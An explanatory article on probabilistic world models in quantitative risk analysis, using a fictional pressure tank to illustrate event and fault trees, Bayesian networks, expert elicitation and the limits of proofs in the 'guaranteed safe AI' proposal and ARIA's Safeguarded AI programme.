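# Probabilistic world models for quantitative risk analysis, and how to tell whether they represent the real world

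## What a probabilistic world model is and what risk analysis needs from it

Quantitative risk analysis estimates the probability or frequency of harmful events in a system, such as a reactor losing its coolant, a spacecraft's heat shield failing, or a patient dying under anaesthetic. The accidents that matter most are usually too rare for analysts to estimate their frequency by counting, and some have never happened. Analysts therefore calculate these estimates from a model, a description of the system that contains the possible events and a probability for each.

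A risk figure is first a statement about a model. "One rupture in 10,000 years" means that ruptures occur at that rate in the model. Someone has to establish whether they occur at roughly that rate in the plant before the figure can justify building the plant, licensing it or living next to it. Deciding whether to believe the model is harder than doing the arithmetic inside it, which is often easy.

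### Risk as a list of scenarios

A standard definition of risk comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each set of answers makes one row of a table, with a scenario $s_i$ (a sequence of events leading to an outcome), its probability $p_i$ and a measure of the damage $x_i$. The risk is the whole table:

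$$R = \{\langle s_i, p_i, x_i\rangle\}, \quad i = 1, \dots, N$$

Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula "probability times consequence" because it can give different risks the same value. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 1,000 people and a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing one person both come to 0.001 expected deaths. To preserve the difference, the analyst sorts the rows by damage and adds up the probabilities starting from the worst. This produces a curve showing the probability of at least a given level of damage. The best-known curves of this kind appeared in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, a US government assessment of accidents at nuclear plants.

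In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) added a subscript "c", for "complete", to the set, meaning that it should include all possible scenarios, or at least all the important ones. This is difficult because rereading the list cannot reveal a missing scenario. The 1981 definition already had a partial remedy, an extra row for everything the analysts had not thought of. They would estimate its probability from the evidence that no such event had occurred so far. The extra row makes the gap visible, but the absence of past events is weak evidence about very rare ones.

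Kaplan and Garrick argue that risk is relative to the observer. Their example is a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that people had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching in was not risky, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. They concluded that "absolute risk" always turns out to be somebody else's perceived risk. They also held that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at identical figures, so an estimate should depend on evidence and not on temperament. This seems right as an account of what a risk estimate is, but an estimate can fit the available evidence and still miss a real hazard, as the man's did.

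### The model behind the list

The table does not explain where its rows come from. A world model can generate them. It is a rule that takes a state of the environment and an action, and gives a probability for each possible next state. With $S$ for the set of states, $A$ for the set of actions and $\Delta(S)$ for the set of probability distributions over states, the rule is a function

$$m : S \times A \to \Delta(S)$$

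and $m(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next when someone takes action $a$ in state $s$. A slightly richer version appears in a position paper on safety guarantees for AI, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their function also covers what the system observes at each step, and it may return a set of distributions where no single one seems justified.

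Kaplan supplied the link between the function and the table when he described a scenario as a path through the system's state space. There is a planned path, on which everything works. An accident leaves that path at an "initiating event", such as a broken pipe, and runs on until it reaches an end state. For a fixed starting state and a fixed series of actions, the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

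$$P(s_1, \dots, s_T) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} m(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Attach a measure of damage to each end state, group the paths that differ only in detail, and the triplets come out.

To estimate the risk of a harm, the model's states must include whatever the harm consists of. A model of a tank that tracks pressure but not whether anybody is standing nearby can give a rate of ruptures but not of injuries. The states must also include any history that matters, because the function takes only the present state and the action as input. If a valve that stuck last month is more likely to stick today, then "stuck last month" has to be part of today's state. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a world model need not describe the world completely, and that coarser states can make a proof easier but the predictions less accurate. The analyst needs a *sufficient* model, one accurate enough in the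 respects that matter for the risk question.

### A pressure tank

The tank in this example and all its numbers are fictional. Its pressure rises above the safe limit 0.1 times a year on average, or once a decade. A relief valve should then open automatically, but it fails 1 time in 100. An alarm also sounds, and an operator should open a second vent by hand, but fails to do so 1 time in 10. The tank ruptures if both the valve and the vent stay shut, and opening either one prevents this.

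| Scenario after an overpressure event | Calculation | Frequency per year | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve opens | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 | Released gas |
| Valve sticks, operator opens the vent | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.0009 | Released gas, repair |
| Valve sticks, operator fails | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.0001 | Rupture |

The last row gives the headline figure, a rate of 1 rupture in 10,000 years. Over a working life of 40 years, that is about a 0.4% chance of a rupture, which could happen as early as the first week.

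A world model of the tank has states such as "normal", "overpressure", "overpressure with the valve stuck", "vented" and "ruptured". The probability of moving from "overpressure" to "vented" is 0.99, and the probability of moving to "overpressure with the valve stuck" is 0.01. From that state, the probability is 0.9 for "vented" and 0.1 for "ruptured". The model also includes actions, such as running the tank at half load, which would presumably change the chance of overpressure.

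The calculation is questionable because it assumes that the valve and the operator fail independently. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) gives the general rule that the probability of two events together equals the probability of one times the probability of the other *given* the first. The calculation therefore requires the operator's failure rate when the valve has stuck, but the table uses the operator's overall failure rate. The two rates are equal only if the failures are independent. Without that assumption, the component failure rates don't determine how often the tank ruptures. With a valve that fails 1 time in 100 and an operator who fails 1 time in 10, the tank never ruptures if the operator always succeeds when the valve sticks, and it ruptures once in 1,000 years if the operator always fails then.

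Paté-Cornell regards modeling the dependencies between component failures as a critical part of the method, because assuming independence can make failure look far less likely than it is. For example, an earthquake or a flood strikes every component at once.

### Frequencies and degrees of belief

The valve's "1 in 100" can be a frequency, meaning that in the long run the valve sticks on one demand in every hundred. It can also be a degree of belief, meaning how confident the analyst is that the valve will stick next time. People have argued for two centuries about which of these should be called "probability". Kaplan and Garrick thought both camps were right about different things. They used "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a state of knowledge.

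Frequencies still give meaning to probabilities that express degrees of belief. A probability of 0.632 means being as confident as you would be of drawing number 632 or lower from a basket of well-mixed coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. It means the same for a horse race, even though nobody can run the race a thousand times.

The two ideas combine. An analyst who does not know a frequency $\phi$ can spread belief over its possible values with a density $p(\phi)$, which Kaplan and Garrick called "probability of frequency". The probability of the event on the next trial is then the average:

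$$p = \int_0^1 \phi \, p(\phi)\, d\phi$$

Suppose the tank's valve comes from either a good batch that fails 1 time in 1,000 or a bad batch that fails 19 times in 1,000, and the analyst thinks each is equally likely. The average is 1 in 100, so the table doesn't change and the rupture rate is still once in 10,000 years. But that rate is an average of two possibilities, and the tank's actual rate is either once in 100,000 years or about once in 5,300 years.

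Averages also give the wrong answer when the same unknown enters a calculation twice. If a second valve from the same batch replaces the operator, squaring the average failure rate of 1 in 100 gives 1 in 10,000 for a double failure. The correct figure, found by squaring each batch's rate before averaging, is 1.81 in 10,000. That is nearly twice as much, even though valves within either batch fail independently.

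Risk analysts call the two layers *aleatory* and *epistemic* uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is the randomness that remains even when the probabilities are known, and epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the probabilities or of the model itself. Paté-Cornell gives the example of a die. If it is well balanced, the only uncertainty is which face will come up, but if it may be loaded, the chances of each face are also uncertain.

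Authors disagree about what separates aleatory from epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) treats aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure under study and epistemic uncertainty as a property of the person studying it. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) instead calls uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. This second definition fits practice better. In the tank model, whether the valve sticks on a given day is pure chance, but a technician who measures the rust on its spring could predict much of this variation, because the technician has a more detailed model of the same valve. So "aleatory" is best read as describing variation that a particular model treats as chance.

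Even then, the model of chance is based on limited data, as Li and colleagues stress. In their example, a structure's strength averages 50 units with a standard deviation of 10, and the load on it averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. Both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), and the structure fails when the load exceeds the strength. These values give a failure probability of 0.0027, but all four are estimates. If the average strength is 45 instead, the probability rises to about 0.010, nearly four times as high.

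Paté-Cornell values Bayesian probability (degree of belief) because it can cover both kinds of uncertainty in one measure, but Li and colleagues warn that blending them biases the analysis and misleads readers. Whether to report a single blended number or keep the two separate probably depends on the decision. The blended number is right for a bet on whether this one tank will rupture next year. An owner deciding whether to pay for a valve inspection needs the epistemic part by itself, because that is the part an inspection can reduce.

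### Where a model can fail

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses risk models in its decisions about reactors. The nuclear industry calls this kind of analysis probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The 2017 revision of the NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009) divides epistemic uncertainty into uncertainty about a model's numbers (parameter uncertainty), its structure (model uncertainty) and whether its list of scenarios is complete (completeness uncertainty).

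In the tank example, the numbers are wrong if the valve actually sticks 1 time in 50, which doubles the rupture rate to once in 5,000 years. The structure is wrong if the valve and operator don't fail independently, and that error can multiply the rate by ten. The list is incomplete if corrosion can thin the wall until the tank bursts at normal pressure, because the table has no row for that. More data on valves and operators would not fix this omission.

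Analysts handle uncertainty in the numbers best. They can put a distribution on each number and carry it through to the result. The checks NRC asks them to make include one for the shared-batch effect described above, which it calls "state-of-knowledge correlation". On completeness, the guidance covers only the items that analysts know are missing from the model's scope, and it describes conservative or bounding calculations for them.

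NRC also notes that leaving an initiating event out of the model creates epistemic uncertainty and does not add to aleatory uncertainty. If the tank model omits corrosion, an analyst could simulate it a million times, with valves sticking at random, and get a wide range of outcomes, none of them caused by corrosion. A wide range of outcomes is therefore not evidence that the analyst has accounted for omitted events.

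These categories overlap. A dead sensor that disables both the valve and the alarm can be classed as a structural error, because it breaks an independence assumption, or as a missing scenario, if the sensor failure is treated as an event in its own right. The NRC includes omitted initiating events under model uncertainty in one passage but keeps completeness as a separate heading. The choice of category matters little as long as someone looks for the sensor failure.

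### A proof about the model

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems in safety-critical roles to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and they argue that testing alone cannot provide the necessary assurance. Their proposal, "guaranteed safe AI", has three components. The *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification "with respect to the world model", or at least bounds the probability of harm under that model.

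A policy $\pi$ is the system's rule for choosing actions, and a specification $\psi$ assigns each policy and world model $m$ a number $\psi(\pi, m)$ between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if the result falls in a permitted range. The expression includes the world model but not the real world itself.

In the tank example, the policy is to open the vent at every alarm, and the specification is that the chance of rupture in a year must not exceed 2 in 10,000. The verifier multiplies 0.1 by 0.01 by 0.1, gets 1 in 10,000, and issues a certificate. We assume that the proof has no errors and that a machine has checked every line.

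Someone then traces the wiring and finds that the relief valve is electrically driven and takes its signal from the same pressure sensor as the alarm. Every time the valve has stuck, the cause was a dead sensor, so the alarm was silent too and the operator did nothing. The valve still fails 1 time in 100 and the operator still fails 1 time in 10 overall, so the separate maintenance records for each match the model exactly. But the tank ruptures once in 1,000 years, five times the permitted rate.

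The proof correctly shows that the rupture rate is within the limit if the tank behaves as the model describes. The real tank behaves differently, so the proof does not establish that its rupture rate is within the limit. Checking the proof again with a better theorem prover would not help, because this is only *verification*, which checks the reasoning relative to the model. Finding the mismatch requires *validation*, which checks the model against the real system for a stated use.

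Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires the model to include all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to be an over-approximation, which allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. An over-approximate tank model would allow any relation between the two failures instead of assuming they are independent. The best provable bound would then be once in 1,000 years, which would not meet the specification, and the owner would learn that the tank's safety was unproven. That is much better than the false certificate, although the model would still not cover corrosion.

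They also sketch how doubt about the model could enter the guarantee. If a policy provably satisfies a specification over $n$ steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, then the specification holds in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. The formula is sound, but guaranteeing a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 over a year of daily steps would require $\epsilon$ to be below about 1 in 3.6 million. The proof cannot justify that figure, so the evidence for it would have to come from elsewhere.

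Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that a more uncertain model gives a weaker guarantee. This helps only with the uncertainties someone thought to include. The second is that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because a dangerous plan needs only one path that works, while a guarantee has to cover every path, and because people can't audit a model buried inside an AI system. They also concede that interpretability and accuracy may conflict where the model has to include human behaviour.

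Their last and strongest reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. A million safe miles in a self-driving car support a low failure rate only while conditions stay the same, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them. The test log doesn't record the assumption that conditions will stay the same. Because the tank model includes its independence assumption explicitly, a reviewer can check that assumption by inspecting the wiring.

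## How the model is built

An analyst usually builds a risk model in six steps: draw the system's boundary, choose the variables, list the starting events, connect those events to outcomes, supply the probabilities, and compute the result. The order is loose, since an analyst who discovers a new starting event while working on the probabilities may have to go back and redraw the boundary.

### From a boundary to a list of events

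The boundary of the pressure tank model contains the tank, the relief valve, the pressure sensor, the alarm, the operator and the hand-operated vent. The pump that feeds the tank is outside the boundary, so the model includes its faults only through the rate of overpressure events, 0.1 a year. If the owner replaces the pump, the model does not update that rate.

The earlier table treats pressure as either normal or too high. This is enough if the valve and the operator always act in time. If the wall can withstand the excess pressure for only ten minutes, the model also has to track time, because a vent that opens after fifteen minutes counts as a success in the table even though the wall has already ruptured. More detailed variables require more probabilities, each of which must be estimated, so it makes sense to add detail only where it could change the answer.

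Analysts list starting events by going through the system's parts and sources of energy, reading accident reports from similar plants, and looking for anything else that could disrupt the system's planned operation. For the tank, they might find a blocked outlet, a heater fault and a nearby fire. They can merge these into one event, "overpressure", if the valve and the operator respond to all three in the same way. A fire that could jam the valve and drive the operator out of the room needs its own entry.

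### Event trees and fault trees

An *event tree* begins with one starting event and branches wherever a device or a person can work or fail. Here is the tank's:

```
Overpressure (0.1 a year)
├─ relief valve opens (0.99)        gas released           0.099
└─ relief valve sticks (0.01)
   ├─ operator opens vent (0.9)     gas released, repair   0.0009
   └─ operator fails (0.1)          rupture                0.0001
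```

The tree's three end points are the rows of the earlier table, but the tree also shows the order in which the valve and the operator act.

The event tree doesn't show why the operator fails, but a *fault tree* can. It traces a single unwanted event back to failures of individual parts, through AND gates (every input must occur) and OR gates (any one input is enough).

```
Rupture
└─ AND
   ├─ overpressure (0.1 a year)
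   ├─ relief valve stuck (0.01)
   └─ vent stays shut
      └─ OR
         ├─ alarm silent (0.01)
         └─ operator misses a sounding alarm (1/11)
```

The OR gate gives a chance of $1 - 0.99 \times \tfrac{10}{11} = 0.1$ that the vent stays shut, so the rupture rate is still once in 10,000 years. But now the analyst can trace each cause further back and see whether two branches meet. In the wiring that defeated the certificate in the previous section, a dead sensor both kept the valve shut and silenced the alarm. Write $O$ for overpressure, $D$ for a dead sensor and $H$ for an operator who misses a sounding alarm. The tree then simplifies:

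$$O \wedge D \wedge (D \vee H) = O \wedge D$$

The operator no longer appears in the calculation, and the rate is 0.1 × 0.01 per year, or once in 1,000 years. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a fault tree as deduction in probabilistic logic, which fits this example well. Large analyses commonly combine an event tree for the sequence of events with fault trees that give the probability of each branch.

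### Bayesian networks and Markov decision processes

Gates are all-or-nothing, while many real causes only make a failure more likely. A *Bayesian network* can express this. It has a node for each variable, arrows from each variable to those it directly influences (with no loops), and a table of probabilities at each node given the values of its "parents", the nodes with arrows into it. The probability of any full combination of values is the product

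$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

Suppose that frost occurs on 20% of days, and that it stiffens both the valve and the handle of the vent. The valve sticks with probability 0.03 in frost and 0.005 otherwise. The vent stays shut with probability 0.3 in frost and 0.05 otherwise. Averaged over the year these are still 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, but the probability that both fail is

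$$0.2 \times 0.03 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.005 \times 0.05 = 0.002$$

That is twice the figure under independence, and the tank ruptures once in 5,000 years (assuming that overpressure is equally common in all weathers).

The network also lets the analyst reason from effects to causes. If someone reports a stuck valve, the probability of frost rises from 20% to 60%, and the probability that the vent will stay shut rises from 10% to 20%. The analyst could write 20% on the last branch of the event tree, but would need to know the figure already.

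The network above covers one overpressure event and includes no decisions. A *Markov decision process* adds time and actions. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of the next state given the present state and action, and a cost or reward. The first three parts make up the world model $m(s' \mid s, a)$ from the previous section.

The tank's state can include the years since the valve's last service. If the valve sticks with probability 0.005 in the first year after a service, 0.01 in the second and 0.015 in the third, servicing it every three years gives an average of 0.01, the figure in the event tree. Yearly servicing halves that average and lowers the rupture rate to once in 20,000 years. The "1 in 100" therefore depends on both the valve and a maintenance policy that the event tree doesn't include.

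To find the lowest achievable chance of rupture, the analyst works backwards from the last year of the tank's life. Let $V_t(s)$ be the chance of a rupture by the end, starting from state $s$ in year $t$. It is 1 if the tank has already ruptured and 0 for an intact tank at the end. In between,

$$V_t(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} m(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{t+1}(s')$$

A computer can solve the equation exactly for a model this small. Analysts often have to simulate larger models by drawing random scenarios and counting the bad ones, which is slow when the bad ones are rare. A simulation of 10,000 tank-years produces one rupture on average, and about 37% of such simulations produce none. Estimating the rupture rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about a million tank-years.

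### Where the numbers come from

Failure records are the obvious source for a component's failure probability. If valves of this type have stuck 3 times in 300 demands, the estimate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. The records may also come from valves in cleaner plants or with better maintenance than the one being modeled, and the interval doesn't account for that difference.

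Physical simulation can estimate probabilities for which nobody has records, such as the chance that a worn tank wall bursts. An engineer assigns a distribution to the wall's thickness, the steel's strength and the peak pressure, draws a value from each, solves the equations for stress, and repeats. The estimate is the share of runs in which the wall bursts. This method replaces one unknown probability with several unknown distributions, which helps only if measurements can determine them accurately enough. In the previous section's example from Li and colleagues, a modest error in a structure's average strength nearly quadrupled its failure probability.

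When analysts have neither records nor a usable simulation, they ask experts. Expertise is a weak guarantee of good probabilities. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 professional studies were statistically accurate. Those studies used the *classical model*, which tests the experts and weights them by the result. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed it in the late 1980s.

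### Cooke's classical model

For each unknown quantity, an expert gives three values: a low one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high one that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. The expert also answers about ten "seed questions" from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food-borne illness, in which experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested in 2016 contained salmonella. The answer was 200.

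The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, into which the truth should fall with probabilities $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$. After $n$ seed questions, the analyst computes the observed shares $s$ and measures their distance from $p$:

$$I(s,p) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln \frac{s_i}{p_i}, \qquad \text{statistical accuracy} = 1 - F\big(2n\, I(s,p)\big)$$

Here $F$ is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that an expert whose percentiles were right would do at least this badly by chance. If five of the ten true answers fall in each of an expert's two middle intervals, the expert scores about 0.55. If instead six fall outside the expert's stated ranges, three on each side, and two fall in each middle interval, the expert is overconfident and scores about 0.002, some 300 times lower. The formula is an approximation.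 Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, concede that it is not very good with so few questions, though it can pick out large differences between experts.

An expert could score well on accuracy with ranges too wide to be useful, so the second score, "informativeness", is higher for more concentrated distributions. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight. Accuracy scores vary by orders of magnitude and informativeness scores usually don't, so the weights depend mostly on accuracy.

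The analyst then takes a weighted average of the experts' whole distributions. Averaging their percentiles is easier but can produce large errors. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. On the salmonella question, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distributions was close to the true value of 200, with or without performance weights.

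### Whether the weights predict better

Performance weights do well on the seed questions used to set them. The quantities of interest would be a better test, but their true values rarely become known, so researchers set the weights using some of the seed questions and test them on the rest.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, cross-validated performance weights in 33 studies, setting the weights on 80% of the questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the studies, where the score was the product of accuracy and informativeness. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would have a probability of about 0.001. Cooke and colleagues extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights scored higher in 42.

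Performance weights do better than equal weights because they produce narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, their average accuracy score was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights, where a perfectly accurate forecaster would average 0.5. Informativeness rose by enough to compensate. A risk analyst who uses the weighted panel therefore gets tighter answers that are slightly less accurate.

Earlier tests gave less consistent results. Colson and Cooke recount that Clemen, who first raised the question, found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which chance could easily explain. They also report that Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none across 40. These researchers had removed one question at a time, and Cooke argues that this biases the test against performance weights. In his example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another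 gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The two experts deserve equal weight, and together they forecast 50%. Removing one tail, however, gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, so the forecast for the missing tail drops to 32%. Removing a head likewise lowers the forecast for heads to 32%. The argument is sound and explains at least part of the disagreement.

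The weights don't directly reward a median close to the truth, but when Eggstaff and colleagues cross-validated the older studies, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions. These predictions are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they reuse the same few hundred questions in different splits.

Cooke wrote or co-wrote most of this work. In an outside test, *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) used thirteen questions about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. They found that weighting can improve the group's answers but comes with "no a-priori guarantee of improvement". In *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, Rongen, Nane and colleagues, including Cooke (2025), rescored the 49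 studies using five measures of accuracy, and performance weights did better on four of them. Scoring by a measure other than the one that set the weights is a useful check, but it doesn't replace testing on new questions.

Weighting the experts cannot correct an error that they all share. In Nane and Cooke's table for a 2018 study of ice sheets, the true answer to one of the 16 seed questions lay at about the 95th percentile or higher of the distributions given by 18 of the 20 experts. Seed questions also differ from the typical risk question. Experts who are good at estimating salmonella counts may or may not be good at estimating how often a new type of valve will stick, and if the valve sticks once in 10,000 demands, it will take a long time to check their estimates.

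### Models that machines write

People can write a whole model by hand when they know or control the surroundings, and engineers have done so for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will work for an AI system that deals directly with people, economies or ecosystems, and they discuss ways to automate model-building.

One way to build the model is to train a neural network on records of what happened, to predict the next state from the present state and an action. The network can capture patterns that nobody wrote down. It can also assign high probability to wrong predictions in unfamiliar situations. And because it is a black box (people can see its inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other), a reviewer has no independence assumption to find and question.

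Another way is to have a language model write a *probabilistic program*, which is ordinary code with random choices in it. Each run produces one scenario. For the frosty tank, a program for one overpressure event needs four lines:

```
frost       ~ Bernoulli(0.2)
valve_stuck ~ Bernoulli(0.03 if frost else 0.005)
vent_shut   ~ Bernoulli(0.30 if frost else 0.05)
rupture     = valve_stuck and vent_shut
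```

Anyone who can read code can see that frost affects both failures and that nothing else links them. Programs can also contain loops and create new objects as they run, so they can describe a site with an unknown number of tanks, which a fixed network cannot. Dalrymple and colleagues expect predictive accuracy to be the main difficulty, since a readable program can still be wrong.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes that a language model keep revising the world model while an AI system works. His example is a delivery robot in a warehouse that meets a blocked corridor. The language model writes a small world model in PRISM, a formal language for probabilistic systems. A model checker, software that computes whether such a model satisfies a requirement, looks for violations such as collisions. The language model then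 revises the program, the robot acts on it, and the robot's new observations are used in the next round. These observations are needed because the model checker checks only the program and cannot detect a forklift that the program leaves out. The proposal is a research agenda, and the full loop has no results yet.

A third way is to infer a probability for each of many candidate models, or "theories", from data. By Bayes' rule, the probability of theory $T$ given data $D$ is

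$$P(T \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid T)\, P(T)}{\sum_{T'} P(D \mid T')\, P(T')}$$

An analyst is considering two theories of the tank. In the first, the valve and operator fail independently. In the second, to which the analyst initially gives a probability of 10%, a dead sensor causes every valve failure and silences the alarm each time. Then the valve sticks and the operator does nothing. That inaction had a probability of 0.1 under independence and 1 under the dead-sensor theory, so the probability of the dead-sensor theory rises to $0.1 / (0.1 + 0.09)$, or about 53%. After one incident, it is slightly more likely than independence.

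The sum is easy to compute with two theories, but there are so many possible programs that computing it exactly is usually infeasible. Dalrymple and colleagues point to two approximations. *Generative flow networks* are neural networks that learn to produce theories roughly in proportion to their probabilities. *Sequential Monte Carlo* keeps a population of candidate programs and, as data arrive, copies those that predicted well and drops those that didn't. More computing improves both, but it can't add a theory that the language for writing theories cannot express.

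### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to building the world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column of the table below lists what people could inspect under each approach.

| Level | World model | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design | The data and the code, but no stated assumptions |
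| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions, case by case |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models | The models it produces, and how much credence it gives to models from the scientific literature |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-made, that human experts have fully audited | Every variable, causal link and probability |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | The proof, the laws and the assumed starting conditions |
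| 5 | None; the safety specification must hold in every possible world | The specification and the proof |

Levels 0 and 5 both lack a world model. At Level 0, nobody has written the assumptions down. A Level 5 proof needs no assumptions about the world because it must hold in every possible one. Level 5 is therefore out of reach for most physical harms. For example, a relief valve would not protect a tank in a world where steel was as weak as paper.

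At Level 4, a "sound abstraction" is a coarse model that still allows for everything the detailed physics allows. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that even perfect physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physical laws alone don't determine. They also put hand-written models at Level 4 or 5, which is hard to reconcile with their definitions. An engineer could write the tank's event tree by hand and take its "1 in 100" from maintenance records rather than deriving it from physics. Once experts had audited that tree, it would fit Level 3 better.

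A single system can use stronger models for its sensors and weaker ones for the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible human behaviours and proving that the system is safe under each one, which avoids predicting what anyone will do.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has been trying to build tools for this kind of modelling since 2024. Through its Safeguarded AI programme, ARIA originally planned to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Part of the programme's funding was for a team to train specialised AI systems to use its tools.

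ARIA dropped that part in November 2025. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), programme director David Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected that many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would arrive anyway, and thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have selected no team. The programme would broaden its modelling and proof tools instead.

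Nora Ammann, who had become programme director, wrote a new programme thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she reports that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for training AI systems into the tools. She says the programme changed course partly because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so it now aims to make society more resilient.

The programme wants a modelling language that gives people a common foundation for expressing and combining many existing kinds of model. To model a tank realistically, for example, an analyst currently has to join three formalisms, because the pressure follows a differential equation, the valve moves at random between a few states, and the controller is software. Ammann wants the new foundation to handle continuous and even infinite-dimensional states, random and non-random change, and both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty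 (the kind for which no single probability seems justified). The programme hopes to build it using category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together. She compares it to the relational model of 1970, which became the basis for SQL databases. The foundation is still a goal, and the programme ends in late 2027.

Cybersecurity comes first among the applications. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. One precedent is HACMS, a US defence research programme whose verified software components withstood sustained attack by testers, including on a manned helicopter. ARIA justifies the choice by citing the growing threat of AI-assisted attacks and the quick feedback that software offers. Software is also much easier to model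 than a steel tank, because the code largely determines what a firewall does and no such document exists for corrosion. A verified firewall would therefore be weak evidence that anyone can build a sufficient model of a chemical plant.

Physical systems such as energy networks and medical devices are to follow as the tools mature. Ammann also lists scientific models of climate, epidemics and economies, and suggests that verification of these models may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

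## What it means for a model to be sufficient

The event tree for the pressure tank leaves out the paint colour and the wiring that lets one failed sensor disable both the relief valve and the alarm. Both omissions make the tree an incomplete description of the tank, but only the wiring affects the rupture rate, which it raises tenfold. An account of sufficiency has to explain why an analyst may ignore the paint but not the wiring.

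### Truth, general accuracy and adequacy for a purpose

Truth is too strict a standard for judging a model. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, notes that scientists usually know from the start that a model is false as a description, because they simplified it themselves. She therefore thinks it misguided to gather evidence that a model is true. It is also risky, because people who believe that data have confirmed a model in general may trust outputs that its simplifications have made inaccurate.

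General predictive accuracy is too loose a standard for sufficiency. Suppose the tank has the dead-sensor wiring. The event tree predicts 0.0999 gas releases a year without a rupture, and the true figure is 0.099, so the error is under 1%. The tree's most probable outcome after an overpressure event is that the valve opens, which is correct 99 times in 100. A model with the correct wiring would make the same prediction, so scoring the most probable outcome can't distinguish the two models. Yet the tree predicts one rupture in 10,000 years, when the true rate is one in 1,000.

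Parker's standard is *adequacy for purpose*, which has a weaker and a stronger form. A model is adequate in an instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. It is adequate in a context if using it would very probably achieve the purpose for a given type of use, defined by the kind of user, the method and the circumstances. Risk analysis mostly needs adequacy in a context, because an owner wants a model whose right answers don't depend on luck.

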